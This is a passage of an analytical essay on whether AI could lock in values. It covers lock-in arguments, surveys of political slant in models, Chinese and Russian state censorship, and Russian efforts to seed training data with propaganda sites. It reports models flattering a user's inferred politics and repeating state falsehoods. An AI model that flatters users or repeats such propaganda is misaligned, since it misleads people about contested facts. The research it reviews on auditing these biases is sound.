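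Hanson similarly suggests in *Will World Government Rot?* that global governance may cause the whole world system to decay. That could make a global regime poorer and less competent without ending it. When a country decays, its neighbours can overtake or conquer it, but a world government has no neighbours, so it could fall only from within. Loyal AI would remove many of the people who might otherwise bring it down.

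Hanson is also sceptical that anyone could take over the world. He thinks the only scenario in MacAskill's book that comes close has a single AI very quickly outgrow everyone else, and he considers that unlikely. MacAskill's later essay relies on a somewhat weaker assumption. He argues that if AI speeds up its own development, a country with a small lead could soon have a decisive one. This is plausible, but nobody has seen it happen, and the argument for worldwide lock-in depends heavily on it.

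Hanson sees more danger in the remedies. MacAskill wants institutions strong enough to limit competition between values while people work out which ones are best. An authority with that much power could lock in whatever its members happened to believe. MacAskill acknowledges a "lock-in paradox" in his book: preventing a worse lock-in means locking in some institutions first.

### Rival states

In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky calls lock-in a weak point in his argument that this may be the most important century in history. He thinks advanced technology could remove most of what has kept societies changing, including death, the turnover of generations and governments' limited ability to see what is going on. It seems less likely to remove competition between societies, because even a government with complete control over its own people can still face attack from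 another.

He gives three reasons why competition might end anyway. The first country to develop AI that automates research could gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead in science within months. The major powers might agree on how to divide up space and keep to the agreement. Or settlements in space might be so easy to defend that nobody attacks them.

If competition continued, its outcome might still be predictable, but no government would have chosen it. Karnofsky expects competition to favour the most ambitious, hardworking and aggressive beings. A reader of MacAskill's short summary, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, asked whether rival immortal institutions would bring back natural selection. If they did, a doctrine that weakened its state would tend to disappear, however faithfully the state's AI had preserved it.

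This makes the last resort against drift much less useful. A state that banned new technology and philosophy to protect its doctrine would fall behind rivals that did not, so it could keep the ban only if it had no serious rivals or if they could not gain by attacking it. North Korea has deterred its rivals for decades with nuclear weapons and China's support, despite being very poor. Such a state could therefore last a long time in one part of the world, but it would be much less likely to spread its doctrine elsewhere.

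### Evidence from today's models

Experiments with current models suggest that the stances they learn in training can be durable or easy to remove, depending on the method of retraining. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) put 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion to models at many points during post-training, and used another model to classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. The models learned the stances in the first set of example answers they were trained on, often very early. Later training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers usually changed little, because the two answers in a pair usually took similar stances. When the researchers created pairs whose answers clearly disagreed, this training could change the models' stances.

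In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained eleven versions of a small model on different mixtures of typical Democratic and Republican answers to American survey questions. A second round of training on a roughly balanced set of example answers made all eleven even-handed. Training instead on a balanced set of pairs of answers left them close to where they had started, and with some combinations of methods, some versions could not be made even-handed with any mixture. Other models that learned from these ones also picked up their preferences.

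So a new government that had access to a model and chose the right method could probably change the model's answers. This is only modest evidence against lock-in, because the models were small and both studies measured answers to questions, not what a model would do if it were put in charge of something. Values that retraining could change would still be locked in if nobody with access wanted to retrain the AI, or if the AI itself controlled access.

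China's politically trained assistants show that a government can supervise what models say, and the government could later supervise systems that hire teachers or allocate land. Chinese companies also write test questions to check models for official values, which is a first step towards specifying those values as goals that an AI could pursue.

But giving approved answers doesn't show that an assistant has the doctrine as a goal. Like the Peking University students, it may only have learned what to say when asked. A better test would give it a simulated job, such as dividing up a ministry's budget, without mentioning the doctrine, and set up the job so that favouring the doctrine makes the assistant do worse at it. An assistant with the doctrine as its goal should still favour it across many different jobs, including ones that look nothing like the official test questions.

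## The view that liberal and developer-chosen defaults carry a comparable risk

An assistant can also favour values that no government chose. Suppose a young man in a Javanese village asks an assistant whether to turn down a job in Jakarta to look after his parents. It tells him to think about what he wants from life, set some boundaries and perhaps pay for a carer. This advice would seem like common sense in California, but his grandparents might think it shameful, and nobody in the village had any say in how the assistant talks about families.

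A model's default is the stance it takes when nobody has asked it to take one. A few companies, mostly American and Chinese, choose the defaults of assistants used worldwide. Some critics think this could entrench the companies' values much as a ministry could entrench a party's. None of the seven premises in the earlier argument about persuasive assistants involves a government, and two of them may fit a private company better. ChatGPT reaches far more people, in far more countries, than any Chinese assistant, and its users have less reason to suspect propaganda than they would if a ministry supervised it.

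### Why good intentions are not enough

Most developers probably want to help people, not indoctrinate them, but they can still be sincerely wrong, and lock-in would preserve their mistakes just as well as it would preserve lies. The American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. If well-meaning American developers had built assistants in 1960, those assistants would have told gay users all over the world that they were ill, and would have cited the best medical authorities.

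A developer's intentions also depend on particular people, who may leave the company, sell it or give in to a large customer. Good intentions still matter, because a developer who wants to be right has a reason to correct an error once somebody points it out, while a censor has a reason to hide it.

### What researchers have measured

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) compared 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. They had each model describe 3,991 political figures, such as Edward Snowden, in up to six languages, rather than asking for its opinions. In a new conversation, they showed the model each description it had written and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, from very negative to very positive. They also grouped the figures under 61 labels, such as support for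 the European Union, to see which causes each model described warmly.

American models answering in English were more positive about Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models answering in Chinese were more positive about Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Models from different American companies also differed. Google's Gemini favoured figures associated with equality and sustainability, while Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, favoured those associated with national sovereignty and centralised authority. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to Grok.

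The paper's title is stronger than its method supports. Buyl and colleagues didn't measure the creators' beliefs, and they say they didn't try to identify what caused the differences. The study also over-represents Western figures and includes no models newer than 2024.

*Democratic or Authoritarian?* (Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from 2024 and 2025 in English and Mandarin. One test was the F-scale, a 1950 measure of authoritarian attitudes made up of 30 statements, such as "An insult to our honor should always be punished." In English, the models generally disagreed with the statements. All eight scored as more authoritarian in Mandarin, but the difference was statistically significant for only four.

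The researchers also asked 39 questions, adapted from opinion polls, about the leader of each of 197 countries, and turned the answers into a score from −1 (unfavourable) to +1 (favourable). The table gives the average score for democratic leaders minus the average for authoritarian ones.

| Model | Maker's country | Democratic lead in English | Democratic lead in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | United States | 0.15 | 0.10 |
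| Gemini 2.5 Flash | United States | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (many refusals) | United States | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Grok 3 Beta (many refusals) | United States | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek V3 | China | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3 235B | China | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Ministral 8B | France | 0.19 | 0.04 |

In English, both Chinese models favored democratic leaders over authoritarian ones by a wider margin than GPT-4o did. On this test, the language of the question mattered more than the maker's country, which doesn't fit well with the idea that each company's models simply reflect its own culture. The Mandarin result is also less dramatic than it sounds, because democratic leaders gained too. Averaged over the eight models, the switch to Mandarin raised authoritarian leaders' scores by 0.17 and democratic leaders' scores by 0.10. The researchers forced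 the models to choose from fixed answers and asked each question about a leader only once in each language.

When researchers asked language models to name role models of 222 nationalities, about 14% of the names in English and 19% in Mandarin were authoritarian political figures, including Fidel Castro and Bashar al-Assad. The models may have responded as if "role model" meant someone historically important.

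There is some evidence that developers' choices produce national slants. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared seven small, downloadable models before and after post-training. It gave each model invented disputes between two countries and asked which side had acted more justifiably. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral about China before post-training, but favoured it by odds of about 18 to 1 afterwards. The three Western models moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it. Six out of seven moving in the expected direction could easily be luck, since seven coin tosses give a split at least that lopsided one time in eight. The models may also have had biases before post-training that the test didn't bring out.

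A more basic weakness of questionnaires is that a model's answers depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 500 questions on which American Democrats and Republicans disagree most. With no information about the user, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' on 70–77% of questions. That share fell to 14–43% when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican and rose to 85–93% when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat. The models also identified the Democratic answer as the one an unidentified user wanted about three-quarters of the time, perhaps because multiple-choice politics questions usually come from academics.

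This finding partly undermines the argument that defaults impose one culture on everyone. If the young man in Java mentioned that his family was devout, he might get quite different advice. But an assistant that tells people what they seem to want to hear isn't neutral either, and many users never mention their politics.

A score near the centre doesn't prove neutrality. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested eight Gemma and Qwen models on the Political Compass, a popular online quiz, in 300 variations of wording, format and language. Most leaned left and libertarian on average, but their scores varied a good deal with the wording, language and answer format. A model that picked answers at random would average exactly at the centre, so the moderate scores of the smallest models may only mean that they hardly understood the questions.

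Other 2026 results broadly agree on the default lean, except for Grok's. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), which used role-play instead of a quiz, seven of eight models scored between 19 and 39 on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Grok scored about −8, not significantly different from zero, and its answers varied much more between scenarios. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) notes that some studies place Grok with the left-leaning majority, while another found it to be the only right-leaning model of eight. No study cited here covers the leading models of autumn 2026.

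### How companies and the US government set defaults

Some American developers publish the rules they train their models to follow. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude compares the model's position to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms and generally not volunteer opinions on subjects such as abortion. It should be willing to make the strongest case for views it doesn't hold, and should speak plainly where the evidence is clear. OpenAI's Model Spec similarly tells models to take an objective point of view and not to steer users towards an agenda, but to say clearly that something like genocide is wrong.

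Both companies have asked members of the public for their views and then decided themselves what to do with the answers. In 2023 Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans help write an experimental set of principles, and in 2025 OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in various countries and changed some of its rules as a result.

xAI's changes to Grok are the clearest public example of a company adjusting an assistant's politics. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its hidden instructions, and then began publishing them. In early July it told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI withdrew the instruction and apologised. The New York Times reported that autumn that Musk had also objected when Grok named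 misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. He promised to fix the answer, and the next day Grok named low birth rates.

President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, calls "diversity, equity, and inclusion" one of the most pervasive and destructive ideologies that developers build into models. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Developers of these models must not intentionally encode partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The White House also wrote in the order that the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market.

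*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the Office of Management and Budget, requires agencies to put the two principles into new contracts and to be able to end a contract if a supplier refuses to correct violations. Agencies may ask about hidden instructions, filters and bias test results, and about any changes the supplier made to comply with another government's rules. That last question could help expose foreign state ideology in a model. The memo doesn't apply to national security systems, and it expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it. Hickok (2026), writing on the legal site Lawfare, criticised it for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

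Agencies have since taken different approaches. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, issued its own contract clause on 28 September 2026, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the agency dropped its drafts' ban on partisan judgements and now requires only "reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity. But it kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend their use at any time. In October the Pentagon told its buyers to use both original principles and to give suppliers 15 business days to answer complaints about a model's output, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI*.

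These rules are much weaker than China's. An American company that refuses them loses federal customers but can still sell to everyone else, while a Chinese company without approval can't offer its assistant to the public. But an administration that defines neutrality mainly by naming its opponents' ideology is using its purchasing power to move defaults toward its own views, and a later administration could use the same contracts to move them back.

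### Whether the differences from state doctrine would hold

Buyl and colleagues think the variety among models may be healthy for democracy, and they would rather see regulators prevent monopolies than enforce neutrality. People who dislike one company's defaults can switch to another's, but this only helps if the alternatives differ. If seven of eight models lean the same way, most people who switch will get a model with much the same politics. Many people also use whatever their school or employer chose, and only one assistant may work well for speakers of smaller languages. ChatGPT is so popular that one company's choices already reach a huge number of people.

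Government purchasing could narrow the range further without any law against dissenting models. A developer that sells the same model to agencies and to the public may find it cheaper to maintain one version that passes the federal test than two versions. It would have a reason to avoid answers that officials might call ideological, even in conversations with users in Java. If several large governments each bought only models that met their own test, suppliers might make national versions instead, preserving some variety between countries but reducing it within each one.

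Free criticism has worked several times. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people in February 2024, after users mocked its images of racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Journalists and users exposed the changes to Grok within hours or days. A Chinese newspaper could not have campaigned against Doubao's account of Tiananmen. Criticism may also make people harder to persuade, since *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that a model has less influence on people who think it is biased.

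But critics mostly notice answers that look ridiculous. Journalists are unlikely to report on a model that encourages moving to Jakarta slightly more than staying at home. Complaints in Javanese are less likely to reach a company's managers than complaints from an American senator. Over time, companies may become responsive to people who can embarrass them while remaining unaware of other people's concerns.

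China also publishes its rules, so publication alone matters less than it may seem. The difference is that an American can quote OpenAI's rules against OpenAI in a newspaper or before Congress. Published rules describe how a model should behave, but a company's conduct can differ from them, and readers can't tell from them which answers the company rewarded in training. Anthropic's constitution doesn't cover some of the company's specialised models. Companies that publish voluntarily can also stop, and xAI began publishing Grok's hidden instructions only after an embarrassment.

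The most important difference in a single conversation is probably the assistant's willingness to present opposing views. If the young man in Java asks for the case for staying, a good assistant will make it well, perhaps better than his grandparents could. A state assistant that follows an official line can't do the same for someone who questions party rule. But the developer still decides which questions count as contested, and its values can easily influence that decision. Most people in the Netherlands and most people in Nigeria consider same-sex marriage a settled question, but they give opposite answers. An assistant that presents both sides to everyone is treating the question as open, a position that many people in both countries would reject. People also can't ask for an opposing view unless they know it exists.

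Companies can revise their defaults quickly, as xAI did, and Chinese developers can do the same when the party changes its line. The important difference is who can demand a revision. In China the regulator can, while elsewhere that power usually lies with the company's management, under pressure from customers, journalists and governments. Users in other countries can do little except stop using the model. They can't reliably correct a slant through prompting, either. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) found that simple instructions to be unbiased had only a limited effect. People who run a downloaded model can retrain it, but that takes money and skill.

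All five differences make a developer's defaults harder to lock in than a state doctrine, mainly because nobody has forbidden the alternatives. But they do little to prevent a gradual shift in which people in many countries adopt the assumptions of a few companies without any debate. How much variety would disappear if everyone used the same few models is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on whether later models inherit the slant.

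### Whether liberal defaults protect later change

Defenders of liberal defaults say that some of these defaults aren't comparable to a state ideology because they keep other values open to change. If an assistant tells people that they may criticise the government, hear the other side and vote for someone else, they can later use those freedoms to reject liberalism, whereas being told that party rule is beyond question gives them no means of rejecting the party. One liberal default of this kind, in Anthropic's constitution, is that Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks.

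The obvious reply is that defenders of every doctrine say something like this about it. Soviet textbooks taught that the dictatorship of the proletariat was temporary and would lead to a stateless society. Churches have suppressed heresy to protect people's freedom to reach heaven. Liberals who want to make an exception for liberalism are therefore making a claim that others have made for their own doctrines, and they shouldn't be the only judges of whether the exception is justified.

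One can compare the risks by looking at whether opponents of a doctrine can win while it is in force. Voters in liberal democracies have often removed liberal governments and sometimes elected people who wanted to restrict liberal freedoms. Soviet voters had no way to remove the Communist Party for seventy years. A similar test for an AI assistant would be to ask it for the best case against its maker's values, or for help organising a lawful campaign against its maker, and compare its response with the help it gives the other side.

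This defence covers fewer defaults than people sometimes claim. It covers a rule that lets users hear both sides of an argument about abortion, because the rule helps to keep the matter open, but not a default that favours either side. It also doesn't cover the advice to the young man in Java to put his own goals first, because that is a view about how to live, and people can change their minds later without accepting it.

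Even the defaults that do keep matters open put some groups at a disadvantage. The Amish, a Christian community in the United States, take their children out of school at about fourteen, partly to limit their exposure to the outside world, and in 1972 the Supreme Court upheld their right to do so. An assistant that gave every Amish teenager a fair account of other ways to live could do real damage to that community, even if it didn't push any of them to leave. But a teenager who had heard the alternatives could still decide to stay, and would have much more of a choice than one whose assistant had concealed them.

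## Whether models in use carry state ideology

Comparing the risks of state doctrine and developers' defaults requires knowing how much state doctrine the models already carry. That doctrine can come from pretraining text, or from post-training and filters that a developer added to satisfy a government. Researchers have mostly tested American models for the influence of pretraining text and Chinese models for the influence of developers.

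### State news in the training text

Waight and colleagues searched for wording from Chinese state-coordinated media in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset built from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They compared its documents with 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and with 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long stretches of wording with these articles.

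The share was much higher among documents that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions, where between 3% and 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Pages about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. The higher shares matter more, because a model's answer about Xi Jinping depends mainly on pages about Xi Jinping. Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded all those sites would still include most of the copied text.

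Waight and colleagues also say that the matches outnumber pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia by 41 to 1. This comparison inflates the ratio because it counts the state's material by copied wording but Wikipedia's by web address. When they searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, the ratio was 12 to 1.

Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so the second study tested what their models had memorised. The researchers took 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The models had almost certainly seen the phrases in training, but official slogans appear in so many places that nobody can tell which sources they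 came from.

The third study tested whether such text changes a model's answers. The researchers took Llama 2, a Meta model trained on very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics, or ordinary web pages. All versions then had the same post-training in English. When asked in Chinese about China's government, the model trained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave a more favourable answer than the original in almost 80% of comparisons. The other two sets also made answers more favourable, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages both answered that it was, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democracy.

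The experiment exaggerates the effect of a given amount of text. The model was trained on the scripted articles near the end, and recent text usually has more influence. It had also been trained on little other Chinese text that could balance them. Scripted news can shift a model's answers, and it shifts them more than other Chinese text does, but nobody knows how large the effect is in a commercial model trained on trillions of words.

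### The same question in two languages

If state-coordinated media affects commercial models, it should affect their answers in Chinese more than those in English. In November 2023, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, 70 questions about Chinese politics in both languages. They translated the answers to hide the original language, then asked nine research assistants to choose the answer in each pair that was more favourable to China. The assistants chose the answer to the question asked in Chinese 75.3% of the time. For 191 questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

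With a language model as the judge and a larger set of questions, the share for China ranged from 69% for Claude Sonnet to 88% for Claude Opus. These percentages measure how often the Chinese answer was more favourable, not by how much, so a model whose Chinese answers were always slightly more favourable would score 100%.

The fifth study repeated the comparison with questions real people had asked about Xi or the Communist Party. It used 822 questions from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The models again answered more favourably in Chinese.

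The last study looked beyond China, at 37 countries, such as Vietnam and Norway, that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. In countries with less press freedom, models were more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. In countries with the freest press, there was little difference or a slight one in the other direction.

State media may not be the only reason. Models adjust their politics to whoever seems to be asking, as Törnberg and Schimmel found with American partisans, and a question in Vietnamese suggests a Vietnamese user. But models don't simply favor the user's country, since they are no more favorable to Norway's government when asked in Norwegian. They may still have learned to predict that people in unfree countries want praise for their rulers. The pattern also held when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese for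 comparison instead of English, which suggests that it isn't just a result of English-language writing being unusually hostile to certain governments.

Waight and colleagues accept that none of their six studies is decisive alone, but argue that state control of the media best explains the combined results. They seem right about the direction of the effect, though its size is much less certain. They write in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that they have no evidence that governments influenced the models on purpose.

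### Newer models

The original audits used models from 2023 and 2024 that their developers have essentially retired. In 2026 the researchers repeated several of the studies on newer models and published the results on a website. *Model Audit*, the page on Chinese and English answers, covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine still gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. *Cross-National Audit* reports that the pattern across countries also held.

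The methods changed somewhat. A panel of six models usually judged the answers, and the researchers dropped every question that a model refused in either language. The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro therefore leave out nearly a quarter of the questions. *Memorization Evidence* reports that newer and larger models have memorised more state-coordinated phrases. The researchers now count a match anywhere in the answer, which can only raise the totals, but they rescored the old models the same way. However, they told only the new models to continue the text without comment, which may account for some of the increase.

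DeepSeek V4 Pro's English answers about China were strongly favourable. They described China's political system as a "whole-process people's democracy", the party's own phrase, and its legal system as "fundamentally fair and just". The model's Chinese answers were more favourable than its English ones in only 59% of comparisons. A nearly neutral model might get a similar score, so the score alone doesn't show that DeepSeek V4 Pro is neutral.

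To compare different models in the same language, the researchers used a method that ranks players by who beats whom. Each model has a strength s in each language, and the probability that a judge finds model A's answer more favourable to China than model B's is:

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

*Cross-Model Audit* estimates how pro-China each model is by comparing pairs of answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most pro-China model in both languages. Its odds were about 40 times those of the average model, which means its answer would be the more pro-China one in about 40 of 41 comparisons with an average model.

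### What Chinese models refuse to answer

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, tested four Chinese models and five American ones from 2023 and 2025. They used 145 questions about Chinese politics, taken from Human Rights Watch reports, events censored on social media, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. They generally asked each question in 100 separate conversations.

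When asked questions in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models' answers were also generally shorter, even after Pan and Xu left out the refusals.

The difference in errors was less consistent. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, but the rate for BaiChuan and ChatGLM was about 8%, within the American models' range of 6–10%. One Chinese model's answer disputed that Wei Jingsheng was a democracy activist because no official source called him one. Another model described internet regulation without mentioning censorship. A third described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. The last answer could be a deliberate falsehood,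 or the model may have invented it because censors had removed the true account from its training text.

The Chinese models refused more often in Chinese than in English, which suggests that censored text plays some part. But the gap between the languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. Text alone does not explain these results, because American models learn from the same censored web but did not refuse a lot in Chinese, and Chinese models did not answer freely in English, where there is plenty of writing about Tiananmen. Models also learn what to say about a subject from web pages, whereas a stock apology usually comes from post-training or a filter. Chinese developers most likely restrict answers on purpose, as the regulations described earlier require.

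The gap between Chinese and American models also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology alone doesn't explain it. ChatGLM, which refused least often of the four Chinese models, was released before the 2023 regulations took effect, though its academic origins might also explain its lower refusal rate. Pan and Xu caution that their study can't establish that the regulations caused the refusals. Their count of refusals includes short answers such as "I don't know", and some of these may reflect ignorance rather than refusal.

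This is compatible with Waight and colleagues' results because the two studies hold different things constant. The invented scores below illustrate this by rating how favourable a model is to Beijing from 0 to 100.

| | Asked in English | Asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| American model | 40 | 55 |
| Chinese model | 85 | 90 |

Waight and colleagues mostly compare the 40 with the 55, which have the same developer but different languages. Anything the developer does equally in every language cancels out, so the remaining 15 points could come from the training text. Pan and Xu compare the 55 with the 90, the figures for two developers' models in the same language. Both the training text and the developer can affect a model, and both probably affect DeepSeek V4 Pro.

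### Answers that vanish or turn to China

An answer that disappears while the user is reading it is more direct evidence of intervention. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) asked DeepSeek to list Chinese Nobel laureates. Several scientists' names appeared, but the whole answer vanished when it reached "Liu". Evidently, the model produced the name and a filter then removed the answer.

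For *Controlling information in the age of AI*, RSF asked DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen more than 100 questions on about 30 topics in 2025. All three praised China's system as superior to Western democracy. Qwen called reports of concentration camps for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, "baseless speculation", and Ernie blamed "forces hostile against China" for such "rumours". RSF found almost the same behaviour in English, French and Japanese as in Chinese. RSF doesn't report how often each kind of answer occurred, so we can't tell how typical these examples are.

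The censorship also varies between models. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, found that DeepSeek and Zhipu's GLM-4.5 refused to discuss the trial of the journalist Huang Xueqin and the activist Wang Jianbing, while Ernie and Doubao answered in detail. Moonshot's Kimi K2 described an attack outside a primary school using articles that had since been deleted from the messaging service WeChat. A user could sometimes find information that one Chinese assistant withheld by asking others.

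The CEIAS study tested whether China's official line affects models' answers about other countries. In April 2026 it put 40 questions about each of 36 countries, and about Taiwan, to four Chinese models. The questions ranged from food to political opposition. Claude scored each answer from 0 (stayed on the country) to 3 (barely mentioned the country and resembled official Chinese rhetoric). When asked how Australia views the international order, for example, Kimi K2.5 soon moved on to the Chinese Communist Party's commitment to peaceful development.

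For the countries other than Taiwan, 551 of 5,760 answers (about one in ten) scored 2 or 3. Food, geography and most economic subjects were unaffected. The table gives the share of answers that scored 2 or 3 on the ten most affected topics.

| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

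Whether a country was friendly to China made little difference. The models probably learned to recognise sensitive subjects and respond with approved phrases, and did so even when the question was about Estonia. Taiwan was different, since even a question about Taiwanese food could prompt a statement that Taiwan belongs to China.

Each question was asked only once in each language. The study accessed the models through OpenRouter, which passes questions to various companies that run the models, and some of those companies may add their own instructions. The scores also depend on an American model's judgement.

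GLM-5's jump from 8% to 62% between languages doesn't have to come from pretraining text, because a Chinese developer may do most of its political post-training in Chinese. American developers have less reason to teach their models Beijing's phrases in Chinese, so the gap in their models is better evidence that pretraining text has an influence.

### Russian models and the Pravda network

In May 2024 Valery Fadeyev, the head of Russia's Presidential Human Rights Council, complained that the AI assistants Alice, from the technology company Yandex, and Marusia, from the social network VKontakte, refused to discuss the killing of civilians in Bucha or the status of occupied eastern Ukraine. ChatGPT did answer him, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* (2024).

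Less than two years later, Alice was answering in Russian. *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* (Samokhodskyi, 2026) reports an audit in which six assistants were asked seven questions about the war in English, Ukrainian and Russian. Alice endorsed the Kremlin's account in 86% of its Russian answers and refused 86% of the questions in English. Samokhodskyi wrote in the Kyiv Independent that Alice said in Russian that Ukraine had started the war with Western backing and that the Bucha massacre was staged. He also filmed Alice giving a truthful answer about Bucha and then replacing it with a refusal.

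DeepSeek was accurate in English and Ukrainian, but used Kremlin terms in 29% of its Russian answers. The audit asked only seven questions in each language, so Alice's 86% is six answers and DeepSeek's 29% is two. DeepSeek's result could easily be chance. Alice's result is harder to dismiss, especially given the video. It isn't clear whether Fadeyev's complaint influenced the change. Samokhodskyi's *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda* says that the audit wasn't meant to prove intent.

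*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a larger comparison of how models describe political figures, found that YandexGPT and GigaChat (made by the state-controlled bank Sber) refused most often when asked about people born in Russia. They also refused very often in Russian. Both sometimes used identical stock refusals, which suggests a filter. But Google's Gemini app refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other rich countries, so refusing to discuss domestic politicians isn't in itself a sign of state control.

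Russia has also tried to reach foreign models. The Pravda network publishes huge numbers of automated articles on about 180 sites and subsites that have very few human readers. The analysis website Re: Russia says the articles are meant for the programs that collect text for search engines and chatbots. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, reports that the web archive Common Crawl held only 37 of the network's articles in November 2024. It says the number has since grown by orders of magnitude but is still tiny compared with the archive's billions of pages.

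DFRLab thinks the articles will "almost certainly" skew future answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. That is plausible for a narrow subject in a language with little other text, but it is a prediction. Developers can also exclude a known list of 180 sites much more easily than Chinese scripted news, which has spread across the ordinary web.

More attempts are likely. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported on leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor linked to the Kremlin. According to *Russia Infiltrates AI and Search Engines With Massive Fabricated News Network*, from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, the documents described a plan to influence AI models with fake reference sites, news outlets and research centres. The OECD's *Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets AI Systems via Fake Websites* (2026) puts the number of fake sites in the thousands.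 The documents are good evidence of intent, but they can't establish that any model's answers changed.

Assistants can also draw on state media when they search the web for an answer, even if they weren't trained on it. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, put 15 questions about the war to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in five languages. About 18% of the 300 answers cited sources linked to the Russian state, according to Odessa Journal's *AI is advancing Russian propaganda narratives in Europe*. Some of the questions were deliberately loaded, and an answer can cite a Russian source to contradict it.

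There is much less evidence about assistants supported by other authoritarian governments. Waight and colleagues' comparison covers countries such as Turkmenistan and Vietnam, but it tests how models developed elsewhere describe those governments.

### Refusal, omission, falsehood and advocacy

Audits often apply a single label, such as "censorship" or "propaganda", to very different answers that affect users in different ways.

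| Type of answer | Example | What the user can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Chinese assistants won't discuss Liu Xiaobo | That the subject is forbidden |
| Omission | An account of China's internet rules leaves out censorship | Nothing, unless they already know about it |
| False statement | Alice says that the Bucha massacre was staged | The claim, which they may be able to check |
| Advocacy | DeepSeek calls China's legal system fundamentally fair | An opinion, which may sound official |

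Refusals are the best measured because they are the easiest to count. They may also be the least useful to a government, because users can see that something is being hidden. Omission is probably more effective, but it is much harder to measure because someone has to decide what a complete answer would have included.

Published figures often combine these types. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, tested five Chinese assistants with ten false claims that favour Beijing. The assistants repeated or failed to correct the claims 60% of the time, according to The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models*. That figure includes both false answers and answers that change the subject.

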